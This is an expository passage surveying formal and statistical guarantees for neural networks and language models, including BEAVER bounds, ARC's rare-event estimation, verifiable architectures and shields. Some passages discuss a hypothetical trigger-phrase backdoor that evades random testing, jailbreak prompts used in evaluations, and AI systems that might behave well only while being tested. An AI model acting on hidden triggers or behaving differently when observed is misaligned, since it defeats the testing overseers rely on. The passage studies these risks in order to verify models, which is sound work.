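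The bound holds only for the distribution that the trials came from. Suppose 0.1% of the test images for a self-driving car show icy roads, and the car fails on a fifth of those and on no others. Its failure rate in testing is 0.02%, so the bound of 0.1% is correct, and the car has a 55% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. In a winter when 30% of the images show icy roads, 300 times the share in testing, the car fails 6% of the time. Engineers can still bound the failure rate if they can limit how much the distribution shifts. If no input is more than ten times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold.

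An adversary can produce a much larger shift. Suppose a language model misbehaves only when a prompt starts with one particular sequence of five tokens (words or pieces of words). If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a prompt made of random tokens has about a 1 in 3 × 10²³ chance of starting with that sequence. Random testing will almost certainly miss the failure, but anyone who learns the sequence can cause it every time. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, cite jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, as a case where rare inputs become common. Randomised smoothing does protect against an adversary, but only if the adversary's changes to the input stay within the certified radius.

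### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers for each input and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Engineers first choose a score that measures how badly an answer fits an input, such as one minus the probability the network assigns to the answer. They then compute the correct answer's score for each of n labelled examples held out from training.

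With 999 examples and a target of 90%, conformal prediction uses the 900th smallest score as a threshold. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score doesn't exceed the threshold. If the new example is drawn in the same way as the others, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The set therefore contains the correct answer with a probability of 90%, however bad the network is, although a bad network produces large sets.

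The assumption, called exchangeability, is that all orders of the 1,000 examples are equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. It fails when the world changes after the engineers collect their examples, when someone chooses the new input to cause an error, and usually when a controller's own actions affect its later inputs.

The 90% is also an average over all inputs. If a tenth of the inputs are hard, the set could contain the right answer for 94% of the easy inputs and only 54% of the hard ones. In safety work, the hard inputs may be the ones that matter.

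The same ranking argument can bound a network's output instead of a label. Kaulen and colleagues report that the verifier NNV has a probabilistic option based on conformal prediction. The output range this option computes may therefore miss rare outputs.

### Certificates for language models

A language model usually chooses each token at random from a distribution, so the same prompt can lead to a harmless response or a harmful one. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on the probability that the response to a given prompt meets a condition. These bounds hold with certainty because it adds up exact probabilities instead of sampling.

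BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses. Running the model once on a partial response gives the probability of every next token. Suppose a good response is one that doesn't reveal a private email address, and that an address is a single token. The first run gives "No" a probability of 0.7, the address 0.2 and everything else 0.1. Later tokens can't undo the leak, so the probability of a good response is at most 0.8. BEAVER next extends "No", the most likely open branch. The model ends the response there with a probability of 0.9, so the complete response "No", which is harmless, has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The probability of a good response is therefore between 0.63 and 0.80. The 0.17 gap is the total probability of the branches that BEAVER hasn't yet resolved.

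Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always extending the most likely branch takes no more runs than any other method of this type to settle every response above a given probability.

They tested five models whose weights anyone can download, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. One task was to continue a text without toxic language, in at most 32 tokens. They combined 50 texts known to provoke toxic responses with system prompts that encourage bad behaviour, and drew 300 prompts for each model. A prompt counts as risky if the probability of a non-toxic response is below 90%, and as safe otherwise:

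| Model | Average bounds on a non-toxic response | Width in points | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.4% to 90.8% | 22.4 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.1% to 31.7% | 28.6 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.4% to 39.4% | 39.0 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.6% to 78.6% | 22.0 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.2% to 23.7% | 21.5 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

On a second task, completing code without security flaws, BEAVER left between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts undecided. Checking one prompt took about two minutes on either task.

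BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a baseline that draws random responses and adds up their exact probabilities. That baseline is weak because repeated responses add nothing to its total. An ordinary confidence interval would do better. The largest budget, 2,500 runs of the model, is enough for 78 responses of 32 tokens, which would give the probability to within about 11 percentage points at 95% confidence. That range is about as wide as BEAVER's. For four of the models, however, BEAVER needed only about 450 to 600 runs on average, and its bounds can't be wrong by chance.

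The certificates are better at showing that a model is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. A "safe" prompt may still produce a toxic response one time in ten. To prove that a harmful response is rarer than one in a million, BEAVER would have to leave less than a millionth of the probability unresolved, but on the toxicity task it left more than a fifth unresolved on average. The number of branches also grows with response length, and current models often write thousands of tokens.

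The condition is a program that labels responses. For toxicity, this program is a trained classifier, so the guarantee is about the labels the classifier assigns, including any that are wrong. The bounds also apply only to responses drawn from the model's unmodified distribution, and computing them requires next-token probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal.

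Wadhwa and colleagues also combine the exact bounds with sampling. Since they drew the 300 prompts at random, the share of risky ones gives a confidence interval for the whole collection of prompts. A third task tested whether models complete a list of names and addresses with real addresses from the leaked emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in that collection are risky for every model. A different set of system prompts could give a very different percentage.

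Models that write out their reasoning before answering raise a further problem, because people often judge their safety by that reasoning, but the answer can be risky even when the reasoning is safe. In tests on two such models, when the reasoning contained secure code, the answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. When the reasoning included a decision to refuse a toxic request, the answer was risky in only 5.8% and 3.0% of cases, respectively.

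Most other certificates for language models are purely statistical. Wadhwa and colleagues cite 2025 work on harmful multi-turn conversations and on how AI agents select tools, and earlier work on bias. They also discuss a 2026 method by Nazeri and colleagues that computes a lower bound on the probability of harmful content, so it can prove a model unsafe but cannot prove it safe.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

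None of these methods uses knowledge of how the network arrives at its outputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows that such knowledge can shorten a proof. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network's weights carry out.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" proves lower limits on the accuracy of 151 small transformers trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head, which sets how much weight each of the four numbers gets. The limits cover accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. Unlike a statistical bound, a proven limit holds with certainty, but it doesn't identify the inputs on which the network might be wrong.

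The longest proof runs the network on every input. Gross and colleagues examined the network's parameters to find shorter proofs. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention weight as a number one smaller, and the network then copies the numbers in proportion to their attention weights. For the input 5, 20, 22, 9, about 92% of the attention weight goes to 22.

One shorter proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. Because of the way this type of transformer combines its inputs, being right on the relevant simple inputs implies being right on the more complicated ones. Still shorter proofs use the explanation to avoid checking even all of the simple inputs:

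| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Checking only the simple inputs takes about four million times less computation than running every input and loses less than five points. Using the full explanation reduces computation by another factor of 16 but loses another 25 points.

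The averaging trick gives a better bound when parts of the network depend on the same number. Suppose one part adds 0 or 10 to the score of the right answer, depending on a number y, and another part adds 10 when the first adds 0, and 0 when the first adds 10, so the total is always 10. Bounding each part separately uses a different worst-case y for each, which gives a lower bound of 0. Moving the second part's average for each y into the first part raises the bound to 10.

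Proofs of similar length gave better bounds for networks that matched the explanation more closely. A proof can therefore also test an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this purpose and names follow-up work from 2024 and 2025.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the small parts of the weights that no explanation accounts for. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which all the resulting errors add up. For example, 1,000 errors of 0.01 each could add up to 10, but if their signs are random, the total is usually around 0.3. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, and the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof established nothing useful. Large networks have many more layers in which such errors can build up, so this seems a serious problem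 for extending the method to them.

### Estimates without proof

Gross and colleagues suggest analyzing the typical case instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has made this the core of its research. ARC tries to estimate how often a network will behave in a certain way by reasoning from the network's structure under unproven assumptions, so the result is not a formal guarantee.

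The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by testing the whole system would take about 10¹⁸ samples, whereas estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million. But if the same inputs trigger all three conditions, they are not independent, and the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

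ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network is tested on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and returns 1 every time, while a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average of 0. Sampling gives an estimated average of 1, whereas a mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ unless someone supplies a structural reason for the pattern. ARC is this cautious because it is concerned with highly capable systems that might recognise a test and behave well only during it. The same caution seems excessive for ordinary software.

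Wu and Hilton, both of ARC, tested several estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The methods estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top-ranked output on random inputs from each of eight distributions, such as strings of English words. Wu and Hilton ran each model 4.3 billion times on each distribution to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

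Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate for sampling them more often. Activation extrapolation uses the network's internal values, called activations. Its main version splits the activations just before the output into two parts, treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. For example, suppose an output needs two unusual values, one in each part, that each occur once in 10,000 runs. The samples will contain several examples of each value but almost certainly none of both together. Recombining the parts gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁸ for the output's probability.

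Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling requires finding inputs that trigger the output, which may be impossible if a failure is well hidden. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in activation extrapolation.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns zero, the most dangerous error in a safety analysis. The recombination method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events because its two parts are uncorrelated but not independent. Parulekar and Liu also criticise the original scoring because it first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which would be unknown in a real application.

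Their own method reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. For example, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ can be reached in nine steps, each with probability 1/10 given the previous one. At each step, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the output and generates variations of them. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it did better than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and almost equally well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new method also relies on a fitted model of the activations, so errors in the fit carry over to its estimates.

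ARC's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every type of network, some mechanistic method is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation, provided it receives a short description of the network's structure. In 2025 ARC reported methods that achieve this for several mathematical problems, such as estimating what share of assignments satisfies a random logical formula.

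Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extended the results to fully connected networks with random weights. They estimate the average output for Gaussian inputs without running any inputs through the network. For one ReLU unit with a standard normal input, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would need about 340,000 runs to estimate this with a standard error of 0.001. For a whole network, the method estimates, layer by layer, the means and covariances of the units, along with higher-order cumulants, which describe how far the values depart from a Gaussian distribution.

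They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width of the network. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU networks. At a width of 256, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

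The method's advantage over sampling is largest for rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 sampling runs, it estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a typical relative error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would nearly always give an estimate of zero. The method's accuracy is an average over random networks, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular network.

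Training makes the weights far from random, and the method has no comparable accuracy result for trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks published in 2026, shows how difficult they are. One family has to find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy of the network | What ARC achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
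| 10 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Predicted the error rate with a handful of calculations |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matched the efficiency of sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Explained some units but found no competitive estimate |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on the 432-parameter network. In 2026 it opened a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, for better estimates on random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* states that the first round uses networks with eight hidden layers and that current methods break down as depth grows.

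For large trained models, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, gives a reason from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. The researcher admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of using structure formed during training to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

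## Choosing or building a model that can be checked

The methods described so far all try to prove properties of an existing model. A designer who hasn't settled on a model can instead choose or modify one to make the proof easier, but the resulting model is usually less accurate or suited to a narrower range of tasks.

### Compiling a network into a decision diagram

Decision diagrams make a Bayesian network classifier easy to check. They can do the same for a neural network if its inputs and the outputs of its units are all 0 or 1. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) train a network in the ordinary way, then replace each activation function with a step function, which outputs 1 if the unit's weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. They compile each unit separately, connect the results the way the units are connected, and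 compile the whole into one diagram.

The size of a unit's diagram depends on the precision of its weights. The shutdown controller could be written as a single unit that stops the machine when 2p + t + v ≥ 3. Once we have read some of the sensors, the result depends only on the running total and the remaining sensors, and with whole-number weights there are few possible totals. A unit with 256 inputs and whole-number weights between −99 and 99 has at most 25,345 possible totals at each step, so its diagram needs at most about 6.5 million nodes. Each extra digit in the weights multiplies this limit by about ten.

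Shi and colleagues trained single units to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1 in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. Accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision in the weights and 98.6% with two, so coarse weights reduced accuracy only slightly on this easy task. With five digits, all ten attempts at compiling ran out of memory.

They also compiled two networks with several layers that tell a 1 from a 2. Robustness is again the fewest changes that reverse the answer, here counted in pixels:

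| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the diagram | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |

The two networks are almost equally accurate, but one is more than three times as robust on average over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. Nearly all of those images are random speckle, and the difference is smaller on real digits.

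Another diagram revealed a weakness that can't be seen from a test score. It represented a network that told 0 from 1 with 98.74% accuracy, but for one test image, three white pixels were enough to guarantee the answer 0. Shi and colleagues filled in the other 253 pixels to look like a 1, and the network still answered 0.

*Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers networks whose weights are also limited to +1 and −1. Each hidden unit counts how many of its n inputs match a pattern and compares the count with a threshold k. A diagram for this needs roughly k(n − k) nodes, or at most about 154,000 for 784 inputs. The paper's tool handles networks with 784 inputs and 200 hidden units, whereas an earlier method stopped at 64 inputs and five hidden units. The tool counts exactly how many inputs in a region the network misclassifies.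 Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that a yes/no answer is not very informative when at least one such input almost surely exists.

An engineer has to compile the network that will actually run, because a property of the original may not hold after its weights are rounded. There is also no obvious way to extend the approach to large colour photographs, because the inputs take many values and the diagrams would probably become too large.

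### Building the property into the architecture

Some architectures guarantee a property whatever weights training produces, so nobody has to verify it afterwards. For example, if a network has no negative weights and its activation functions never decrease, raising an input can't lower the output. If raising an input should only lower the output, the designer makes that input's first-layer weights negative instead.

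*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes keeping the weights positive as the oldest and simplest way to make a network monotone, and explains its weakness. ReLU is convex, meaning its slope never falls, and so is a network that combines ReLU units with positive weights. Such a network can't represent a risk score that rises and then levels off. For example, if the score is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, a convex function can be at most 0.5 at x = 1, even if the right score there is 1.

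Newer designs avoid this by also taking minimums, since the score in the example is min(x, 1). The architecture in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) has several branches, each of which takes a maximum and passes it through a small monotone network, and it outputs the minimum over the branches. The paper proves that such networks are always monotone and can approximate monotone functions in general.

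Monotonicity also makes other properties easier to prove. If raising any input never lowers the output, then over a given range for each input, the output is highest when every input is at its upper limit and lowest when every input is at its lower limit. Two runs of the network give the exact minimum and maximum. To prove that a monotone controller shuts down whenever two or more sensors fire, we need to run it once for each pair of sensors, with only that pair firing. With 40 sensors, that takes 780 runs instead of about 1.1 trillion.

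*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) compares a design that learns a curve for each connection with the best earlier monotone networks. On COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants reoffend, the new design scored 69.6% and its closest rival 69.5%. Both scored about 65.5% on loan defaults. On heart disease, the new design scored 89.6% and the best rival 91.3%. The constraint applies to only four of the 13 features in COMPAS and five of the 28 in the loan data, according to *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025). All the networks compared are monotone, so the scores don't measure how much accuracy an engineer loses by choosing a monotone network.

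A monotonicity constraint does the most damage when the true relationship isn't monotone. Blood pressure is dangerous when it is too low as well as too high, so a monotone risk score would have to get one end wrong. An input-convex network could handle both ends. Its first-layer weights can have either sign, but its later weights can't be negative, which makes the output a convex function of the input. If the output is below a limit at every corner of a box of input ranges, it is below that limit everywhere inside the box. Checking every corner takes 32 runs for five inputs, but 1.1 trillion for 40. Finding the lowest output is easier, because a downhill search on a convex function can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the lowest point. But an input-convex network can't represent two separate low-risk ranges with a dangerous one between them.

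For photographs, monotonicity and convexity are rarely useful, but a designer can limit how fast the output changes. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r moves its vector of class scores by at most Lr. The gap between two scores then shrinks by at most √2·Lr, which happens when one falls as much as the other rises. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting radius within which the class can't change:

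$$R=\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{second highest score}}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

If L = 1 and the top two scores are 3.0 and 1.6, the radius is 0.99. Computing it takes one run of the network, whereas the earlier randomised smoothing example needed runs on 100,000 noisy copies of the input. The guarantee is also certain and applies to the network itself rather than to a smoothed version.

A small enough L is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound, but usually a very loose one. If each of ten layers could double a distance, L would be 1,024 and the radius in the example would drop to about 0.001. Designers therefore build every layer with a constant of 1, often from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing any distance.

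Most networks of this type had at most 32 million parameters and performed poorly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters. It replaced convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with operations that shift some of the values by one position. It improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at a radius of 1 compared with earlier Lipschitz networks. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies Lipschitz bounds to networks that label every pixel of an image, and adds little training time.

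Two images of different classes that are a distance of 1 apart can't both have a certified radius above 0.5, so large radii are impossible where classes lie close together. Brau and colleagues stress that the certificate shows a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Language models can't easily use the method because attention, which LipNeXt leaves out, has no straightforward Lipschitz bound.

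### Copying a network into a decision tree

An engineer can also train an ordinary network and then copy its behaviour into a simpler model. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, do this for networks that control a machine or play a game. They record the network's action in many situations and train a decision tree on those examples. Because the tree's choices differ slightly from the network's, they lead to situations that rarely arose when the network was in control. The researchers therefore let the tree take control, compute what the network would have done in each new situation, and add the results to the examples. They give more weight to situations where a wrong action has worse consequences.

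Each path through the tree covers a range of values for each input and ends in a single action, so a verifier can check the paths one at a time. Bastani and colleagues proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong, and that another is stable when it balances a pole on a cart. Both trees performed as well as the networks they copied.

These proofs cover only the trees. Suppose a network makes a dangerous mistake in one situation out of 10,000. A record of 5,000 situations drawn independently has a 61% chance of missing it. The tree may then behave correctly where the network doesn't, so a proof that the tree is safe would not hold for the network. To transfer the proof, an engineer would have to show that the two always agree, which is generally as hard as verifying the network directly. The engineer therefore has to deploy the tree itself for the proof to apply.

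This works best with a few named inputs, such as the position and speed of a ball. A tree that takes raw pixels as input would probably need far too many tests to match a good network.

### Putting a verified program around the network

If no simpler model performs well enough, the engineer can leave the network unverified and verify a small program that checks every output. This program, often called a shield, replaces any output that falls outside a set the engineer has proved safe.

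For example, a shield around the shutdown controller could order a shutdown whenever at least two sensors fire. The combined system would follow that rule whatever the controller did. With the controller's existing decisions, it would miss 12.4% of faults and stop a healthy machine in 9.8% of cases. It would also be monotone, so it would meet all four requirements as written with the existing sensors, which no threshold on the fault probability could do. The result is a little odd, because the machine stops when the temperature and vibration sensors fire but keeps running when only the pressure sensor fires, even though a fault is more likely then.

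This shield needs no model of the machine because its rule involves only the inputs and the decision. But a shield that enforces "never hit the obstacle" has to predict the effect of every action, because that rule is about what happens after the decision.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance at speed v is v²/(2 × 6), which is 33.3 metres here. The safe set contains every state in which the gap is at least the stopping distance, and the shield checks ten times a second whether the network's proposed action would take the car out of that set. At a gap of 35 metres, the network outputs an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second later the gap would be 33.0 metres and the stopping distance 34.0, so the shield brakes instead. Full braking reduces the gap and the stopping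 distance by the same amount, so it keeps the car in the safe set, and a car that starts in the set therefore never hits the obstacle.

The proof doesn't use the network's weights, so it holds for a network of any size, but it does depend on how hard the car can brake. On a wet road where the car can decelerate at only 3 metres per second squared, a car that starts braking 33.3 metres away hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. The engineer could assume wet roads everywhere, but the shield would then require 66.7 metres even in dry weather and override the network much more often. The proof also assumes that the sensors measure the gap correctly.

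### Writing an ordinary program

A shield is ordinary code, and so is a controller made of hand-written rules. Proofs about code used to be too expensive for most projects. The proof for the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

Formal verification now takes much less effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many inputs to try to make it crash. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's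 No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports. The work took a few weeks. The proofs assume a single-threaded program and a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. They also establish less than the seL4 proof, which shows that the code meets its specification, so the effort the two required isn't directly comparable.

Nobody has to read the 180 million lines of proof described in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), because a small program checks each step. Kleppmann had argued in *Prediction* (2025) that this makes proofs one of the best uses of language models, since the checker rejects any invalid step they generate. People still have to examine the specification and the model of the processor, because the checker can't confirm that these are correct. In November 2026, *AlphaProof Code*, by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, reported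 proofs of security properties for the code behind the messaging app Signal. Those 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that writing specifications and models has become the bottleneck. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark for verified code and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries.

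Easier proofs make ordinary code more attractive wherever an engineer can write down the rule. They also help indirectly with neural networks, because engineers can verify the code that runs the network, the program that checks proof certificates, and the shield.

A proof about code can cover a huge number of inputs, such as the more than 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible files under 64 megabytes, because programmers give code a structure that the proof can follow. If a loop checks before every step that it is still inside the file, one argument covers all the steps and all the files. Trained weights offer few such shortcuts, and this is a bigger obstacle to proofs than the number of inputs. Gross and colleagues found that the parts of a network they couldn't explain made their short proofs much weaker.

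Complexity theory also limits the proofs that any author, human or AI, can write. Verifying ReLU networks is coNP-complete, so if every true property had a proof of polynomial length that a computer could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers think is false. Some true properties of some networks therefore probably have no short proof. AI can still help by improving the verifiers, as Vibecheck's second place in the 2026 contest suggests.

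### Matching the model to the task

| Task | Suitable model | Available guarantee | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose a fault from a few dozen yes/no readings | Bayesian network with low treewidth | Exact probabilities, and often rules for every reading | Up to hours of compilation, and the graph and tables must be right |
| Compare the effects of actions | Causal model | The probability of harm under each action, or a range for it | Assumptions about causes, or experiments |
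| Classify small black-and-white images | Binary network compiled into a diagram | Exact robustness and counts of violations | Coarse weights and a small network |
| Score applicants when more of a feature should never count against them | Monotone network | Monotonicity for every input | Can't fit a trend that reverses |
| Classify photographs despite small changes | Lipschitz-bounded network | A radius for each image from one run | Usually lower accuracy, and no protection against larger changes |
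| Control a machine using a few measurements | Decision tree copied from a network | Rules for every input, and stability if the machine's equations are known | The tree must replace the network and may perform worse |
| Control a machine using a large network | Unverified network with a verified shield | The machine stays in a safe set | A correct model of the machine, and unnecessary interventions |
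| Process files or encrypt messages | Ordinary program | No crashes, or agreement with a full specification | Writing and checking the specification |
| Answer questions in free text | Language model | Bounds on the probability of a bad response to a given prompt | Minutes of computation per prompt, and often an inconclusive result |

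## Whether labelled graphs are easier to trust than networks

Engineers prefer Bayesian networks and causal models for their readability as well as their ease of proof. A person can read the graph because its nodes have names such as "pressure" and "fault", while the hidden units of a neural network only have numbers. John Wentworth (2022) argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that this advantage in readability is largely an illusion, which started a long dispute among AI safety researchers. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already questioned the similar belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. It also found that people want interpretability for different and sometimes conflicting reasons, which explains part of the later disagreement.

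### The argument from labels

Wentworth starts from a textbook causal graph. The season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The graph matches our intuitions and looks easy to understand.

But the mathematics doesn't use the names, and nothing inside the model connects the node called "sprinkler" to an actual sprinkler. If we replace "sprinkler" with a random string, a program that runs the model gives the same results. The same graph could also describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

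Wentworth sees interpretability as the work of connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world. To find out whether a node labelled "tree" tracks trees, someone has to compare it with actual trees, and the same is true of a neuron that seems to respond to them. Unlabelled units may even be safer, because a name can make people think they understand a node when they don't.

Variable names matter when building a causal model. Suppose two yes/no columns of data, A and B, are strongly correlated. If A is rain and B is a wet pavement, the arrow runs from A to B. If the names are swapped, the arrow runs from B to A, although the data are the same. Analysts use what they know about the variables to choose the arrow's direction, so a wrong name can lead them to draw it backwards.

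### Replies about size and structure

Many of those who replied pointed out that people usually compare a small graph with a large network. A later commenter on Wentworth's post imagines a problem that takes five unlabelled parameters with a probabilistic model and 5,000 with deep learning. The smaller model is clearly easier to understand, but if the counts were a trillion and a quadrillion, neither model would be understandable. The commenter concludes that the post's title was too strong, and that the post really shows that probabilistic models can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

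Wentworth answered that a fair comparison needs models that solve the same problems. Probabilistic models can in principle do anything deep learning can, but only if a program, rather than a person, generates most of their structure. In that case, nobody has chosen what each node means.

Another reply was that developers can train one part of a driving system to find lane boundaries and another to plan a route, or train everything together for the best overall driving. A part with a stated job is easier to test, though the system may perform worse. Wentworth agreed that training parts separately lets people understand somewhat larger systems, but maintained that the central problem of linking the inside of the model to the world is the same. The commenter accepted that for learned probabilistic models the difference is mostly one of degree.

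A third commenter argued that it would be great progress to discover that a neural network was carrying out Bayesian inference on some enormous graph, even if researchers couldn't say what any node meant. Anyone who builds a Bayesian network knows from the start that it works this way. Wentworth partly accepted the point, adding that the graph without the inference algorithm is a circuit much like a neural network. For formal guarantees, the commenter's point seems to matter more than the other replies, because variable elimination and compilation both rely on knowing the graph's structure in advance but don't need the nodes' names.

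Alex Khripin, in *All of Alex Khripin's Comments + Replies*, defended simple models with the example of a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. It works poorly, but its designer can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in autumn. Wentworth replied that the detector is not interpretable, because it doesn't reliably track trees and calling it a tree detector is a mistake. Khripin answered that every system has a limited range of use, and that a detector that works only in daylight can still be useful.

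Wentworth and Khripin were partly discussing different questions. Wentworth was asking whether the label is right, and Khripin whether people can tell beforehand when the model will go wrong. Khripin had once trained a small neural network to approximate a physical system. Guaranteeing that the output was smooth and monotone in regions without data would have been trivial with a linear model, labelled or not, but took considerable effort with a sufficiently complex network.

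### Whether structure survives at scale

The most optimistic reply came from Tan Zhi Xuan, a researcher in probabilistic programming, which represents probability models as computer programs. *All of xuan's Comments + Replies* distinguishes structural interpretability from naming interpretability. A model can have uninformative names and still be built from pieces that people understand. For example, one system learns small programs that describe how a quantity changes over time. An analyst can tell from a program's structure whether the quantity is likely to be periodic, follow a trend or change abruptly, whatever the variables are called. Xuan also expects language models to help by suggesting names for the parts of learned programs.

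Xuan's examples of large models that are both useful and understandable are the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which simulates how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. Perhaps nobody understands any of them in full, but people can understand each part, so size alone doesn't make a model opaque. However, people designed all three, and Xuan acknowledges that programs that can write such models by themselves are still at an early stage.

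Steve Byrnes, replying to Xuan, doubted that the structure would stay readable in a learned model of the whole world. Such a model would have to cover everything from the usual colour of tires to which inequality to try in a mathematical problem, and it might be a billion times more complicated than current examples. Byrnes agreed that deep networks would be even harder to read, but thought this advantage would not help if people could understand neither.

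In a reply to Khripin, Nathan Helm-Burger imagined converting a large neural network into a Bayesian network with a billion nodes, each accurately described in a few paragraphs. Helm-Burger guessed that if people had to close a gap of 1,000 units before they could trust the model with critical decisions, the conversion would close only one to five of them. At one minute per description, one person would need about 1,900 years to read them all.

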